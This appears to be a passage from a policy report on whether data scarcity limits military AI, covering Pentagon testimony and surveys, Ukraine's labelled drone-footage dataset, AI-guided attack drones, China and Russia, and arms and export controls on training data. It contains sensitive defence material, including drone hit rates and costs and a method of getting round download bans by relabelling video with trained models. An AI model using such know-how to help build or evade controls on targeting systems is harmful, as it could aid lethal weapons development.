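| Checking whether a model is right about a military question | Little | Experts' time to agree on correct answers |

GenAI.mil grew quickly mainly because much of its work belongs in the first row. A clerk who needs a travel form filled in, or an officer who needs a long policy document shortened, supplies the necessary data. Commercial training data is good enough for those jobs because the Pentagon's paperwork resembles that of other organizations.

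In the second and third rows, the barrier has shifted from labelling data towards giving models access to it. An organisation that once needed thousands of labelled examples to build a tool for searching its records can now use a ready-made model, as long as the model can access those records. The Pentagon's orders to catalogue and share data suit this situation better than they suited Maven's early years.

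The task in the fourth row still depends on data collection, because a chatbot does not supply pictures of a vehicle that nobody has photographed. General models can do more with a few pictures, as the camouflage experiment with Qwen showed, but someone still has to take them. The figures for GenAI.mil are therefore poor evidence about targeting or autonomous weapons. They also all come from the United States, which has unusually easy access to the companies that build the best models.

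The Pentagon could test the access explanation cheaply by connecting GenAI.mil to some units' email and records a few months before others' and timing the same tasks in both groups. If access produces even half of the twelvefold speedup that the official reports at home, the difference should be easy to see.

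## What officials, officers and vendors say

The Pentagon does not appear to have run such a test, so much of the argument about military data depends on what people say is holding them back. Their accounts include details that audits and user counts miss. But most of them know only one part of the system well, and many have a budget, a career or a product at stake.

### Steckler's eight barriers

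For the August 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, Steckler interviewed people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence companies and universities. The interviewees included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and two officials from Replicator, a programme to field cheap drones quickly. Steckler uses their accounts as examples and doesn't count how many people named each barrier, so the order below is not a ranking. The last column gives Steckler's view of what would happen in a total war against a rival of similar strength.

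| Barrier | Example from the study | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Too little training data; weak computers on small drones | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Causes early delays, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator aimed for thousands of drones in two years and delivered hundreds | Speeds up sharply |
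| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but the worst shortages last |
| Testing and evaluation | A Navy drone helicopter took six years from first flight to clearance | Speeds up, with a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | Units received Replicator drones without guidance on how to use them | Stays hard however urgent the war |
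| Oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but people still authorise force |

Steckler makes no separate forecast for data scarcity, which is one part of the table's first row. The study compares military drones with Waymo's self-driving cars, whose latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where the cars will operate. Austin Gray, an executive at a company that builds crewless ships, said such ships are still worse than people at detecting whales and dolphins because there is so little training data.

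A lack of data does not clearly explain some of the other failures. A defence official said that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Reliable tests, which need data, might have reassured the captain, but so might training or written guidance.

Steckler, who uses autonomous drones as a test case, accepts that software is easier to build and spread, but expects technical limits, institutional habits and integration work to slow it too. The growth of GenAI.mil suggests that these barriers are low for paperwork, but it is weak evidence of whether a captain would trust AI in battle.

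### What officials name as the main obstacle

In 2026 Colonel Richard Becker, the senior communications officer at the Army's intelligence command, told a Washington audience that he wanted to print a T-shirt reading "It's the data stupid". According to GovCIO Media, he complained that the Pentagon has a poor grasp of where its data is and that its policies require separate networks for different secrecy levels and partners. He wants to put all the data on one network and control access there.

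Two chief data officers on the same panel emphasised factors other than data. Markowitz, from the Army, said speed depended on how easily agents fit into a workflow. Jesus Caban, from the Defense Health Agency, worried about untrained staff and about automating bad processes. Their emphasis doesn't clearly go against their interests. Data officers gain when people think data is important, but a data officer who blames the data also admits that the data office hasn't fixed it.

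Headlines can make officials sound more certain about data than they are. GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield* opens by calling access to data the biggest obstacle. But Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, told the panel it covers that the "toughest challenge for us is adoption". He included in that learning to use AI properly, putting it on the right network and giving it access to the right material. The panel also called for a change of culture, so it would be a mistake to count it as support for the claim that data is the main bottleneck.

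Three speakers at an Army technology event in 2026 each named one problem. AFCEA reports that Gabe Chiulli, the technology chief of the Army's cloud agency, named networks, and Lieutenant Colonel Andy Ziskin, a senior data scientist, wanted a plan for collecting information. Both named something close to their own jobs, so they know those problems best but are poor judges of which is larger.

Most of these complaints concern access, and officials often trace access problems to rules. In *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging*, Vergun reports that Bill Streilein, speaking as the CDAO's chief technology officer, said the ability to share data "has been around for a while" and that secrecy was more of a policy challenge than a technical one. His statement is more credible because it agrees with GAO's audit of joint command and control, though it also puts the problem largely outside his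 office's control.

### How the questions shape interview studies

*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough interview study and one of the oldest. It draws on 102 interviews conducted for RAND, a research organisation that works mainly for the US government. The interviews covered 59 sources in the Pentagon, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities.

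Several interviewees described a data crisis. Getting access to the data needed to answer a question could take most of a year, and understanding it another six months. An Army database might record the number of tanks at a base without showing whether the count covered working tanks, tanks assigned to a unit or every tank parked there. Leaders stopped trusting figures because different systems gave different answers. Early Maven staff and the builders of a maintenance-prediction tool had found data quality and availability a primary barrier.

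Data was one of six topics that the researchers chose in advance, along with organisation, advancement of the technology, adoption, innovation and talent. Each interview focused on one or two topics that suited the person's job, so people responsible for data mostly answered questions about data. The researchers found serious problems in all six areas and did not rank them. The counts they reported were for subjects other than data. For example, technical staff said in 16 interviews that nobody had reliable methods for testing AI systems.

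The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sponsored the study, and one of the study's main proposals was to give the centre more authority. That is a reason for caution about its advice on organisation, though less so about the complaints of data staff. One interviewee predicted that better training methods would need less data, making skilled people and compute relatively more important. General-purpose models have partly confirmed this prediction.

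Later studies had the same limitation. CSET's *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* used interviews with 31 experts to study staffing and concluded that the Pentagon was failing to use talent it already had. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be…*, published six years after Maven began, drew on dozens of interviews and called data problems some of the most important barriers. It also listed five other necessary inputs: a worthwhile mission, computing and network access, talent, feedback from users, and a budget. This supports the weak form of the data claim, because a project could fail for lack of any one of the six.

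CSIS also quotes Colin Carroll, a former Maven official, who put the programme's research and testing budget at $257 million a year. He said "probably" $100 million of that went on the software platform and on acquiring, curating and labelling data. Four hundred people worked on labelling alone. These figures are better evidence than opinion that Maven's managers took labelling seriously, but they don't show whether additional money would have been better spent on labels or on something else.

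### Surveys

IBM's *Defense and Intelligence in the AI era* reports the largest survey, which covers allies as well as the United States. In January 2026, Oxford Economics surveyed 600 chief information and technology officers at defence organisations in 34 countries, with 21 percent of respondents in North America. On average, they estimated that half of their data would be useful for AI, a third was in a usable state, and AI systems were actively using a tenth. By those estimates, AI systems are not using about 70 percent of the usable data, so preparing more data would not be enough.

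IBM's analysts found that the strongest predictor of successful AI adoption was system readiness, meaning how well existing software can take in an AI's output and act on it. Respondents said fewer than a third of their systems were ready. Data readiness did not predict success once the analysts controlled for system readiness and the maturity of an organisation's technology.

This is the most direct survey evidence against the strong data claim, but it has weaknesses. IBM defines system readiness in terms close to successful adoption, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. Each respondent rated the data, the systems and the success, so an optimist may have scored all three highly. If cleaning up data helps make systems ready, comparing only organisations with equally ready systems hides some of the data's contribution. IBM also sells the modernisation that its findings recommend.

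Data figures more prominently in the respondents' spending plans. They expected data's share of their AI budgets to fall from 55 percent in 2026 to 43 percent in 2028, but they expected those budgets to more than double. Spending on data would therefore rise by more than half, and data would remain the largest item.

MeriTalk surveyed Pentagon IT leaders after the CDAO's move in August 2025 and asked why AI projects stall. The top reasons were poor cybersecurity planning (44 percent), governance and compliance (43 percent) and lack of funding (39 percent). Among technical obstacles, 45 percent cited the limits of the tools that move information between networks of different secrecy levels, which is a data-access problem. The most common improvement to their platforms was modernising data infrastructure, at 56 percent. The survey could support an argument that data matters little or a great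 deal, depending on which question is quoted.

MeriTalk's summary doesn't give the survey's sample size, and one result looks too favourable. Ninety-seven percent of respondents credited generative AI with measurable productivity gains, though fewer than a quarter said they had scaled AI across their workflows. Small trials can produce real gains, but a figure this close to unanimous suggests that some respondents gave the answer they thought a modern IT leader should give.

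Civilian organisations complain about data too. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Data quality & availability top list of AI adoption barriers* reports that 52 percent of the more than 200 professionals in a PEX Network survey called data quality and availability the biggest obstacle to AI. These businesses don't face military secrecy rules or enemy decoys, so either poor data is a widespread problem or people in many fields tend to blame data.

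### Vendors

In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services hearing that "data is the ammunition in an AI war". Gizmodo's *DoD Partners Call for Central Database for Training Military AI* reports that he said the Pentagon was wasting its data every day because it lacked proper systems for keeping and managing it. He called for a central repository. The Pentagon had awarded Scale a $250 million contract the year before, and a repository of unlabelled recordings would create more work for companies like his.

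Wang knew a great deal about turning raw recordings into training data, so his complaint about retention deserves attention. His estimate that the military generates about 22 terabytes of data a day deserves less, because Lieutenant Sherbinin said a year later that a single warship produces about 150. They may have been counting different things, such as stored files and raw sensor output, but a plan for a repository depends on which figure is right. The slogan comparing data to ammunition doesn't establish a bottleneck either, since data could be essential while something else is in shorter supply.

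The other witnesses were Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the company DataRobot, and Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Mahmoudian praised the Pentagon's ethical principles and said it remained to be seen how well the department would apply them. Kitchen thought China was ahead in raw data collection but that censorship and repression would distort much of what it gathered. His argument usefully corrects Wang's by giving more weight to the quality of data than to the quantity.

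Other companies emphasize problems that their own products address. OpenAI told the government it had underinvested in secure computing, and IBM stresses outdated systems. Blake, chief architect at the cybersecurity company Owl Cyber Defense, argues in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity Is Top Priority* for checking data at every stage from collection to retraining. Each company could be right about the problem it describes, but these problems can't all be the main bottleneck.

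Lieutenant Colonel Dave Harden, the AFWERX officer whose staff carried hard drives around the country, was not selling a product. His account often helps supporters of the data claim, but he also described a problem that data could not solve. Government Executive's *There's a Big Obstacle to the Pentagon's New Strategy to Speed AI* reports his example of a model that predicts an aircraft's battery doesn't need its routine replacement, although maintenance rules may still require the crew to replace it. Harden called changing those rules "our billion-dollar question".

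### Why people may report too many data problems

Developers notice data problems such as a refused login, an empty column or a missing file on the first day, but it may take a year to find out that a project never had a clear purpose. A programme manager who blames the data can also ask for money to fix it, without having to criticise a commander, a contractor or the original idea.

Projects also tend to run into data problems early, and this affects how much fixing those problems would help. The number of complaints about a barrier is a poor guide to the gain from removing it, even when every complaint is true. Suppose that 40 of 100 projects stop because they lack data, and that 45 of the remaining 60 stop later because they have no budget or no willing users. A survey would find the two kinds of failure almost equally common. If the Pentagon fixed only the data problems, three-quarters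 of those 40 projects would presumably fail at the later stage, so only 10 more would succeed, whereas fixing only the later problems would let 45 more succeed.

### Why people may report too few

Officers also have reasons to hide problems. Steckler served in a squadron that paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The pairing worked badly, and some units left the drones behind when they deployed. The Army still named the squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. It also published papers praising the pairing months after announcing that it would retire the Shadow. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure.

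Senior officials have similar incentives, since those who present AI adoption as a success have little reason to discuss the records their models can't reach. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 officials claimed a 1,775 percent rise in AI use, although fewer than half of the Pentagon's staff were using it. The percentage matches a rise from 80,000 users to June's running total of 1.5 million.

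Tarraf and colleagues found that some Pentagon staff resisted sharing data because controlling it gave them power or protected their work from oversight. These staff are unlikely to tell an interviewer that they are the obstacle.

Many people also can't see the problem. An analyst without the right clearance may not know that a useful database exists. Developers can miss a flaw in their training data if the model still does well on its ordinary test, as Shaya's radar network did. Lost recordings are even harder to notice, because a crew that overwrites its radar data has no reason to miss it. The Navy's loss became widely known only because Sherbinin's job was to build AI for its ships.

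## Ukraine, China and other militaries compared

Comparing countries avoids one weakness of testimony because it examines what armed forces have fielded rather than their staff's complaints. If data is the main bottleneck, a force with plenty of usable combat data should field better AI than others, even with ordinary models and modest compute. Ukraine comes closest to being such a force. China has far more compute and a much larger AI industry, but it has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

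### How Ukraine built its dataset

In 2022 a group of Ukrainian volunteers labelled footage from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models on it to recognise Russian vehicles. The models became less useful once Russian troops left northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along those roads, according to CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The group, now called Avengers and part of the defence ministry, moved on to drone footage, which shows vehicles from many heights and angles. Its work feeds Delta, the digital map on which Ukrainian units share what they see.

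The ministry had too few people to label the footage, so volunteers and private companies helped. Avengers kept their work consistent by writing common labelling rules, which the US Army's Project Linchpin was still working on in late 2024. Avengers also built a separate test set that shows, for example, a Russian tank in different colours, in bushes or under an anti-drone net.

The dataset now holds five million labelled frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. At thirty frames a second, that is about 46 hours of continuous video. The Decoder reports that Ukraine has recorded millions of hours of drone footage since 2022, so its labellers have marked well under 0.01 percent of the frames. But UNITED24 Media reports that the labelled frames come from tens of thousands of flights, an average of 50 to 500 frames per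 flight, so they are far more varied than 46 hours of video from a few drones would be.

The amount of raw data matters less than people often assume. Ukraine has clearly got more AI out of less data by labelling a small part of it well. CSIS puts the flow into Delta at tens of terabytes a day, less than the 150 terabytes that Lieutenant Sherbinin attributed to a single American warship, though the comparison is rough because the ship's figure counts raw sensor output.

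Ukraine has also run short of compute. Analyzing recorded footage automatically takes so much compute that the ministry does it only for blurred or high-altitude video and leaves the clearer footage to people. In early 2025, people still did most of the work of identifying and logging what the drones recorded.

The ministry says that the system trained on these frames now processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, notes that nobody outside the system has audited these figures. The ministry gives no false alarm rate. The 70 percent is presumably a share of the targets that people later found in the same footage, so a well-hidden gun that everybody missed would not lower the figure.

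Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, supports the data claim more clearly. Its stations cost about $500 each. When Russia introduces a new type of drone or missile, the team needs about a week to record enough examples for training, and then updates every station remotely. CSIS reports that only 1.6 percent of Zvook's alerts are false. Zvook uses ordinary models. It can adapt quickly because its sensors are already in place, Russian drones and missiles keep flying past them, and its team can label the sounds. Few armed forces at peace have a steady supply of enemy drones and missiles to record.

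### Who may train on the footage

In June 2025 Britain and Ukraine agreed to give British arms makers technology data from the front, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered to let allies train drone software on Ukraine's battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Germany signed a data partnership built on Delta in April, DroneXL reports, and in August Britain became the first foreign partner admitted to the Avengers platform.

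Denmark followed in November with an agreement that lets its forces train models on the five million frames (Nordic Defence Sector, *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform*, 2026). The two countries signed a letter of intent (Singsit, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*, 2026), so they may still have details to settle. Ukrainian arms companies can also apply, but the ministry turns away firms that have Russian owners or managers, face sanctions or operate in occupied territory.

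Users train their models inside the ministry's secure system and can't download the frames. The ministry also removes identifying details and delays the release of new footage to protect soldiers who are still fighting, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Ukraine can therefore let foreigners use its data without giving it to them, which American forces have struggled to do for years. This depended more on a decision by one ministry than on any new technology.

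*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the ban on downloads also gives Ukraine bargaining power, because partners have to keep coming back for new footage. Battlefield data loses value as the fighting changes. Suppose footage loses half its value every year. Four years of steady collection would then be worth less than two years of fresh footage, and a partner that stopped receiving new data would lose half the value of its stock within a year.

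According to DroneXL, the United States had a framework for testing and producing Ukrainian drones in August 2026 but no agreement on data. American developers can still buy labelled footage of the war from Enabled Intelligence. American and Israeli forces also have plenty of combat data, but Steckler and Winter-Levy doubt that it can replace Ukraine's, because most of it is overhead surveillance of much weaker opponents. Maven's experience in its first weeks in Ukraine supports their view, because its models had not been adapted to snow or tanks.

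### What the 70 to 80 percent figure measures

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video link. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, where Russian jammers protect valuable targets. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and flips a switch, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. Steckler cites CSIS's finding that this raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

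CSIS gives those figures in a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of which sell guidance modules. The study describes no trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the modules, and it reports that good pilots do much better than average ones. The last column shows how many drones it would take, on average, to score one hit at each success rate.

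| How the drone flies | Share that succeed | Drones needed per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most small FPV missions, steered by hand | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots, steering by hand | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| With AI guidance | 70–80% | 1–2 |

If the best crews got the modules first, the gain from the AI itself could be closer to a doubling. CSIS describes the gain as three- to fourfold, but that fits only the top of its starting range, since going from 10 percent to 70 would be a sevenfold improvement.

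The figures for 2024 raise another doubt. Steckler puts the price of a guidance module at $300. If an FPV drone costs $500, each hit costs about $3,300 at a 15 percent success rate. With the module and a 75 percent success rate, each hit costs about $1,070. At those prices Ukraine should have put a module on every drone it could, yet in 2024 it ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 drones it built. Supply and integration may explain the small order, since the modules were new and one maker needed several weeks to a month to fit its kit to each new design. The average gain may also have been smaller than the interviews suggested. Use has since grown, and the government wants machine vision on every front-line drone, according to Odessa Journal.

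Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine had retrained public models on its combat data, raising its odds of a hit three- or fourfold. But CSIS credits the gain to autonomous navigation, which removes the need for a steady radio link and a skilled pilot. The software has to follow a target that a person has already chosen, which takes much less combat data than recognising a tank. One company, ZIR, trained its target-recognition model on openly available images, and its kit locks onto targets from a kilometre away. Ukraine's best-known success with AI is therefore weak evidence for the claim that data is the bottleneck, and the detection system in Delta is better evidence.

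Guided drones usually hit a tank but can't be relied on to hit its weak points, so they may disable it without destroying it. Many FPV drones have old analogue cameras, and makers have to add a small computer or a digital camera before the software will run. Steckler found in August 2026 that every system still needed at least one human pilot. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, likewise describes drones that fly without satellite navigation but still need some input from an operator.

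The armed forces are nevertheless testing how much drones can do on their own. Ukraine's ministry lists among its uses a drone that enters an assigned area, finds a target and acts by itself. DroneXL reports that in July a Russian drone chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on its own and killed three civilians. Target recognition and varied, well-labelled images matter far more in such attacks than in those where a pilot has picked the target.

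### Why Waymo's data is hard to match

Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence is using the footage to train new drone models. The collection is about the same size as Waymo's 500,000 hours of driving data, so Steckler's contrast between Waymo's data and the little that military developers have is out of date in terms of volume.

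Waymo's data matches its task better than the drone footage does. Waymo records the streets its cars will drive on, and those streets change little from month to month. A drone may fly over ground that the army has never filmed, or that artillery has flattened since. Other drivers try to avoid crashes and mostly follow the rules, whereas enemy crews hide their vehicles and set out inflatable decoys. Low-flying drones also lack good maps. According to Steckler, camera navigation works best at high altitude, where the software can compare the view with satellite images, and there is no equivalent for a drone flying just above the trees.

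Waymo's experience also weakens the claim that data alone is the bottleneck. Its cars have well-matched data, large sensors and powerful onboard computers, but they still need help from remote workers in the United States and the Philippines in difficult situations. A military drone with equally good data would probably need human help too.

### Russia and China

Russia has fought the war for as long as Ukraine and has its own combat footage. Both countries have worked on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Their large amounts of footage did not bring quick results. After more than four months of early trials at the front, Breaking Defense reported that neither side's AI-assisted drones seemed to have made a measurable difference.

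Export controls have not kept Russia from getting the chips it needs for drones. Investigators have found Nvidia's small Jetson computers in Russian drones, and Steckler reports that Russia buys them through grey-market suppliers. A drone's recognition model needs one cheap chip, and smugglers can move thousands of these chips more easily than the equipment for a large data centre.

The best-known account of China's military data problem is Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024), which reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. In those articles, Chinese experts complained about the collection and management of military data and about the quality of sensors and networks. American officers make much the same complaints. The two militaries may have similar problems, but Chinese experts also read American debates closely and have budgets to argue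 for, which may help explain the resemblance.

The radar dataset ATRNet-STAR is more concrete evidence. The Chinese military laboratory behind it probably would not have spent nearly two years on it if existing public radar images had been good enough. The army may have better secret data, though, so the dataset shows only that labelled radar images take a lot of work to make in China too.

China's armed forces are also reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data, attack the infrastructure that stores it and exploit weaknesses in algorithms, according to Steckler. This training is better evidence of how China expects to fight the United States than of its own data shortages. The exercises could also help China's developers if somebody films and labels the well-disguised troops and vehicles in them.

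Whether chips or data limit China more depends on the kind of model. Drone guidance runs on cheap electronics, and China controls the supply of these to other countries. CSIS notes that it has banned sales of key drone and microelectronic parts to Ukraine. China lacks real examples for recognising American ships or aircraft in combat, and more computing power can only partly replace them. American controls on advanced chips matter most for general-purpose models, which need large data centres and can learn mostly from public text. Combat data is therefore probably the tighter limit on Chinese weapons that find their own targets, while chips are probably the tighter limit on providing Chinese staff officers with the best AI assistants. This is an inference from what each kind of model needs, since China publishes almost nothing about how well its fielded systems work.

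### Britain's access to Ukrainian data

Britain is an unusually open example of a country with a strong AI industry and little recent combat footage of its own. The agreement it signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026 looks like an attempt to obtain that footage. The UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, calls the Avengers database a "goldmine" and offers British universities and companies in return.

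One of Britain's first two projects uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at military bases. The other explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Neither has much to do with labelled pictures of tanks. Britain chose to work on the electronics that limit drones even though it had just gained access to one of the best combat datasets in the world. This only hints at whether officials think data or electronics is the bigger limit, because a ministry picks pilot projects partly for what its companies already make.

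The next step comes closer to testing the data claim. In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, Livingstone reports, especially for drones that have to work without communications or satellite navigation. Britain is also considering using the data to identify targets and support commanders' decisions, a defence source told Janes (2026). Companies could train the same detector with and without the Ukrainian frames and try both versions on footage from British exercises. That would show how much the frames add, and whether they help with vehicles and landscapes Ukraine has not filmed.

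Britain has also paid for data integration. The UK government says a partnership signed with Palantir in September 2025 will help the armed forces make decisions faster and improve targeting. If British targeting does improve over the next few years, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the cause was Ukraine's frames, Palantir's software or better chips.

### Causes that arrive together

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of data from other causes of faster adoption. Ukraine has more combat data than its allies, but it also has a large drone industry, soldiers who report faults within days and a government that fears losing the war, any of which would speed up adoption. DroneXL reports that at a NATO exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian operators using Delta disabled 17 armoured vehicles and put two battalions out of action in about half a day. Delta's shared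 data probably helped, but so did years of practice at finding vehicles with drones. DroneXL doesn't say what AI contributed.

Skydio, an American drone maker, shows how a problem unrelated to data can look like a national weakness in AI. Its older X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies, as American military requirements from the early 2010s allowed, and Russian jamming cut its link. Company staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and used what they learned to build a new model that can resist jamming, CSIS reports. The visits gave the engineers information, but they used it to improve the drone's radio rather than its training data.

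Data can also result from adoption. Ukraine has millions of hours of footage because it flies millions of drones, and it began flying them for reasons that had little to do with AI. A comparison of countries would link more drone data to more drone AI even if the data did nothing to improve the models. Steckler notes that Ukraine's senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones as too crude, until soldiers at the front demanded them. Had the leaders held out longer, Ukraine would have fewer drones and less footage.

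Counting targets hit is a poor way to compare militaries' use of AI, because a country can hit many targets with little AI or use a lot of AI to hit few. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Delta records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, more than the 5,000 that an American official claimed Maven made possible. But Ukraine's count includes infantry, its front is more than a thousand kilometres long, and people steered many of the drones by hand.

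## Data as something arms control could limit

An arms control agreement or export rule could limit a military capability by limiting a scarce input, but this works well only if governments can control who gets that input. A government can clearly ration combat data, as Ukraine does by letting foreign companies train models on its battlefield footage but not download it. It is less clear whether an arms control agreement could do the same.

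### Four properties of a controllable input

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than other inputs to AI. Governments can detect it, because a cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts and fills a large building. They can deny it to others, because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users. They can count it in chips and operations per second. Its supply is concentrated, because one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds.

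Sastry and colleagues also scored data and trained models on these properties. Their score for data covers all kinds, including web pages that anyone can copy. Footage of tanks under fire is not as freely available, so the table adds a column for labelled military data, with scores that are not theirs.

| Property | Compute | Data in general | Labelled military data | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
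| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Deniable | High | Medium | High until a copy leaks | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

Labelled data is easy to hide. At half a megabyte per frame, Ukraine's five million frames would take up 2.5 terabytes and fit on one portable drive. The labelling could be hidden too, even though it takes many people, because labellers look like any other office workers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency advertised its labelling contract publicly, but a government that wanted to hide the work would not.

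Denying rivals access to military data works better than limiting the data through arms control. The secrecy rules that stop Australian officers from opening an American database also stop Chinese officers, so military data is easy to deny for much the same reason that armed forces struggle to use it. After a leak, though, nobody can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues mention the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

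Anyone with access can count frames, but the count is a poor guide to what a model can do. If a treaty allowed each side a million labelled frames, one side could fill its quota with varied footage from thousands of flights and the other with summer pictures of the same trucks. Their models would perform very differently, as Shaya's radar networks did with equal numbers of images taken at different angles.

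The supply of combat data is fairly concentrated, because only a few armed forces have recorded a modern war against a capable enemy. But Ukraine and Russia, which have the most data, are still fighting each other and have little reason to accept limits. Any new war would also create new suppliers.

The high concentration score for trained models fits the largest general-purpose models but not recognition models, which a defence ministry can train on a few chips. The enemy may also recover a copy of a recognition model from any drone that crashes while carrying one.

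### Limits on sharing combat data

Ukraine already restricts its own data without a treaty. A group of suppliers could agree on common terms, such as a ban on using shared footage to build weapons that choose their own targets.

Companies could get round a ban on downloads by using the models they have trained. If a company may take away its trained detector, it can run the detector on its own unlabelled video and use the resulting boxes as new labels. These labels would contain the detector's mistakes, but they would also pass on much of the Ukrainian labellers' knowledge. A strict limit would therefore have to cover trained models as well as frames.

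Such limits would mostly slow countries that have no recent war of their own, such as Britain and Denmark. Ukraine would also lose some bargaining power, and it is moving in the opposite direction. Its November agreement with Denmark provides for a joint working group and cooperation between their arms industries, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026).

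### Export rules on labelled target sets

Export law may already cover some labelled target sets, which are collections of images in which people have marked military equipment. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that export lists can treat training data as "technology" if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach its specified performance. It is often unclear whether data meets that test, but labelling helps to settle the question because people who select and mark data reveal what they want the model to do. Infrared images with boxes around Leopard tanks, for example, have few uses outside the military, unlike ordinary drone video of a road.

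Flynn (2020) argued in the CSET paper *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* that the US munitions list already covered the specific data needed to train a militarily relevant system. Flynn advised against new controls on datasets without military use, arguing that such controls were unlikely to work and would harm American research.

Export controls on data are hard to enforce because someone can send a dataset abroad without any customs officer seeing a shipment, so authorities depend on audits and digital forensics. Some researchers may not know that they are exporters. The rules also generally exempt information in the public domain, and the Dutch team at TNO collected its tank photographs from the web.

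The United States has tried to control the tools for making such datasets. Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) required a licence to send one kind of software to any country except Canada. The software trained neural networks to find objects in overhead images. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the government thought the software might provide a significant military or intelligence advantage.

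The control applied only to software with four features, including a graphical interface for marking objects and a step that evened out differences of scale, colour and rotation, so software missing any one of them was not covered. According to Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*, the control also did not cover the technology needed to develop such software, or products made with the software. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argued that good export controls use a number to mark the boundary, and this one had none. The government extended the control until January 2023. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the rules as they stood in June 2026, shows no later extension, so the control appears to have lapsed.

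SIPRI suggests adding specific AI items to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than forty countries coordinate export controls. Members decide by consensus and include Russia, so the European Union or individual countries could probably act sooner. New rules would mainly slow armed forces that buy ready-made target sets. China, which is not a member, can make its own, as it did with ATRNet-STAR. Flynn describes a similar response to chip controls. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight, the builders used Chinese processors instead, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years.

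### Bans on certain training data

Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* proposes that a treaty on autonomous weapons include safeguards for personal data. The campaign group worries that anyone's data could be used to train a lethal algorithm without their knowledge. A treaty could, for example, forbid training target-selection models on phone locations or faces.

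The treaty's members would have to impose the ban on their own armed forces. A force could evade it by training in secret, since a model's parameters don't include a list of its training data, or by claiming to have removed the names. The ban would slow the development of weapons and software that pick out individual people but would hardly affect tank detectors.

Years ago a US commission on AI recommended export controls on sensitive American data that competitors could use, Global Data Review reported. A rule along these lines took effect on 8 April 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Data Security*, it sets up "effectively export controls" on Americans' bulk personal data and on government-related data, partly because rivals could use the data to develop AI and military capabilities. The rule restricts precise location data for 736 sensitive places, according to Mayer Brown's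 *DOJ Data Security Program* (2025). It also covers anonymised and encrypted data, according to guidance from Georgia Tech.

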